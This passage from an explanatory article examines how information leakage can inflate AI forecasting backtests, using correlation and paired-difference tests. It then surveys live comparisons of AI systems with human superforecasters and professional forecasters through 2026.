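Leakage could produce the same pattern. If a leak moves every forecast halfway towards the outcome, each squared error falls to a quarter of its live value. Squared errors of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36 in the live run become 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 in the replay. The correlation between the two sets is exactly 1, but the Brier score improves from about 0.19 to 0.05.

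Correlation is much better at detecting leaks that affect only some questions. Suppose a share $f$ of the questions leaks completely, at random, so that their errors fall to zero, while all other errors are the same as in the live run. If the live errors have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{1+f\mu^2/\sigma^2}}.$$

If the squared errors have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.20, which are plausible values, the correlation falls to 0.98 when about 2.6% of the questions leak, or 9 of the 347. Those leaks would improve the average score by only about 0.004. If Epochal's figure refers to squared errors, it is therefore good evidence that Time Portal wasn't revealing the answers to many scattered questions.

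The same data could also rule out a uniform leak if the company reported the difference between the two average scores. Because both runs answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out. For errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}.$$

With the values above, this is about 0.002, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting inflation of 0.006. If the two runs had used different questions, the smallest detectable inflation would be about 0.04. A paired rerun can therefore detect much smaller leaks than the tests for a jump at a model's training cutoff can, but it detects only leaks in the environment.

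The correlation between two forecasters' errors also depends on how error is defined. If it is the signed difference between forecast and outcome, even unrelated forecasters will appear similar, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. For example, if each makes independent forecasts scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the events happen, their signed errors will correlate at about 0.96. The 0.49 that Epochal found without web access suggests that this effect doesn't fully explain its result, but anyone repeating the test should state which definition of error they used.

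### Why two live runs are the right comparison

An agent rarely gives exactly the same forecast twice, even on the live web. The model's word choice is partly random, one unusual search can lead it to different pages, and the pages may change between runs. Perfect agreement between a live run and a replay is therefore too strict a standard.

A tester can judge a replay's agreement with a live run by running the same agent twice at the same live moment and correlating the two runs. Suppose the replay correlates with a live run at 0.98. If the two live runs also correlate at 0.98, the replay agrees with a live run as well as a second live run does. If they correlate at 0.995, the replay has changed something. If they correlate at only 0.90, the replay is suspiciously similar to the live run, and the tester should check whether it reused stored results or averaged over many runs.

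The tester should compare the average scores in the same way. If the two live runs score 0.150 and 0.153 and several replays score between 0.149 and 0.154, the tester has no reason to suspect leakage. If the replays all score around 0.140, the correlation doesn't matter much, because something in the reconstruction is making the forecasts better. Missing pages can make forecasts worse and hide a leak in the average, so the tester should also look at the individual questions where the live and replayed forecasts differ most.

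### Agreement between whole systems

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* compares scores from its replay, in which a filter screens the live web, with scores on the live FutureX leaderboard in the second week of May 2026. The correlation across 11 runs was 0.92, and the paper concludes that replay scores closely mirror real forecasting ability.

This is much weaker evidence than a rerun of the same questions. The 11 runs came from only five systems, three of which contributed three runs each, and four of the five used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. The replay and the leaderboard also used different questions. The result suggests that systems that do well in the replay tend to do well live, which helps developers choose between designs, but it can't show that the replay scores are free of inflation.

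The developers' own figures show why. They tested five models with the filter on and with unrestricted access to today's web, where many of the answers were available. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better:

| Model | Unrestricted web | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8 | 22.8 |

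The scores with leaked answers and the filtered scores correlate at 0.93, about as closely as the filtered scores agree with the live leaderboard. The same search skill helps a model find good evidence when the answer is hidden and the answer itself when it has leaked, so the ranking can stay largely the same even when leakage has doubled the scores.

### The superhuman claim of 2024

Claims that AI can outforecast people depend on absolute scores as well as rankings. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, claimed on the basis of a backtest that language models were already superhuman forecasters. The system searched for articles, and a filter discarded those that obviously contained information from after the as-of date.

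Danny Halawi, whose team had built a forecasting system earlier that year, disputed the claim because of leakage, as did Nikos Bosse and co-authors. Paleka and colleagues credit Halawi with warning against relying on stated training cutoffs, and list Bosse's group among those who had already noticed some of the pitfalls of backtesting. Paleka's group also objects to the filter, which can inflate the score both by missing leaks and by removing misleading early articles.

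Even small faults matter for a claim like this because the margins are small. The human crowd beat Halawi's system by 0.03 in Brier score. If the system had found the answers to a random tenth of the questions, its score would have improved by about 0.018, more than half of that gap. So even a filter that catches most leaks can leave it unclear how the system compares with people.

Live results from the same period suggested the opposite. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by a statistically significant margin in a Metaculus contest in the third quarter of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best models were 0.017 behind superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, after improving by about 0.015 in a year.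 That suggests a gap of roughly 0.03 in late 2024.

Neither comparison tested the Center for AI Safety's system, so neither proves that its score was inflated. A live run of that system would have been much more informative. The developers could have saved its forecasts on a few hundred open questions, waited several weeks, and repeated the backtest on those questions with the same search tool and filter.

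### Where live comparisons stand in late 2026

The gap has since become very small. Wilson reports how the bot team did against the professionals in each season, where a negative score means that the professionals were ahead:

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
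| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In the summer of 2026, the ten professionals led the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. Four of the professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the top ten bots, so the results describe the best systems and not AI forecasters in general.

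The Hindustan Times reported that an AI had already won the Metaculus Cup that September and that other AIs came second and fifth. The two results are compatible, because the Cup is open and many of its hundreds of entrants are casual. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much the field matters. In the spring of 2026, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 in the Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

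The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The group included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, and the best system was from Cassi AI. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. AI systems had already reached parity in May on questions generated from data series. Overall parity came somewhat earlier than the institute had expected, as its earlier forecast was November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

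"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the data don't establish a difference but are compatible with a modest human lead. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41.

The main weakness of the comparison is its human predictions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, the company behind the Superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human predictions come from a single exercise. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would let both sides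 answer the same questions again.

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared each entrant with a forecaster who repeats that price. As of 11 August, 442 of the entrants with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price. None had demonstrably beaten it after an adjustment for 527 tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Without the adjustment, testing at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 false successes if every entrant were exactly as good as the price. A system may therefore rank above the superforecasters on these questions because it made slightly fewer harmful changes to the price they were both given.

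Betting real money is a stricter test, because repeating the market price earns nothing. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. A developer at another forecasting company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Future facts can't have leaked into either result. But the $1.94 million was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, the best returns would look spectacular even if luck explained much of the difference between traders. The 6% gain covers only about three months, too short a period to tell skill from luck.
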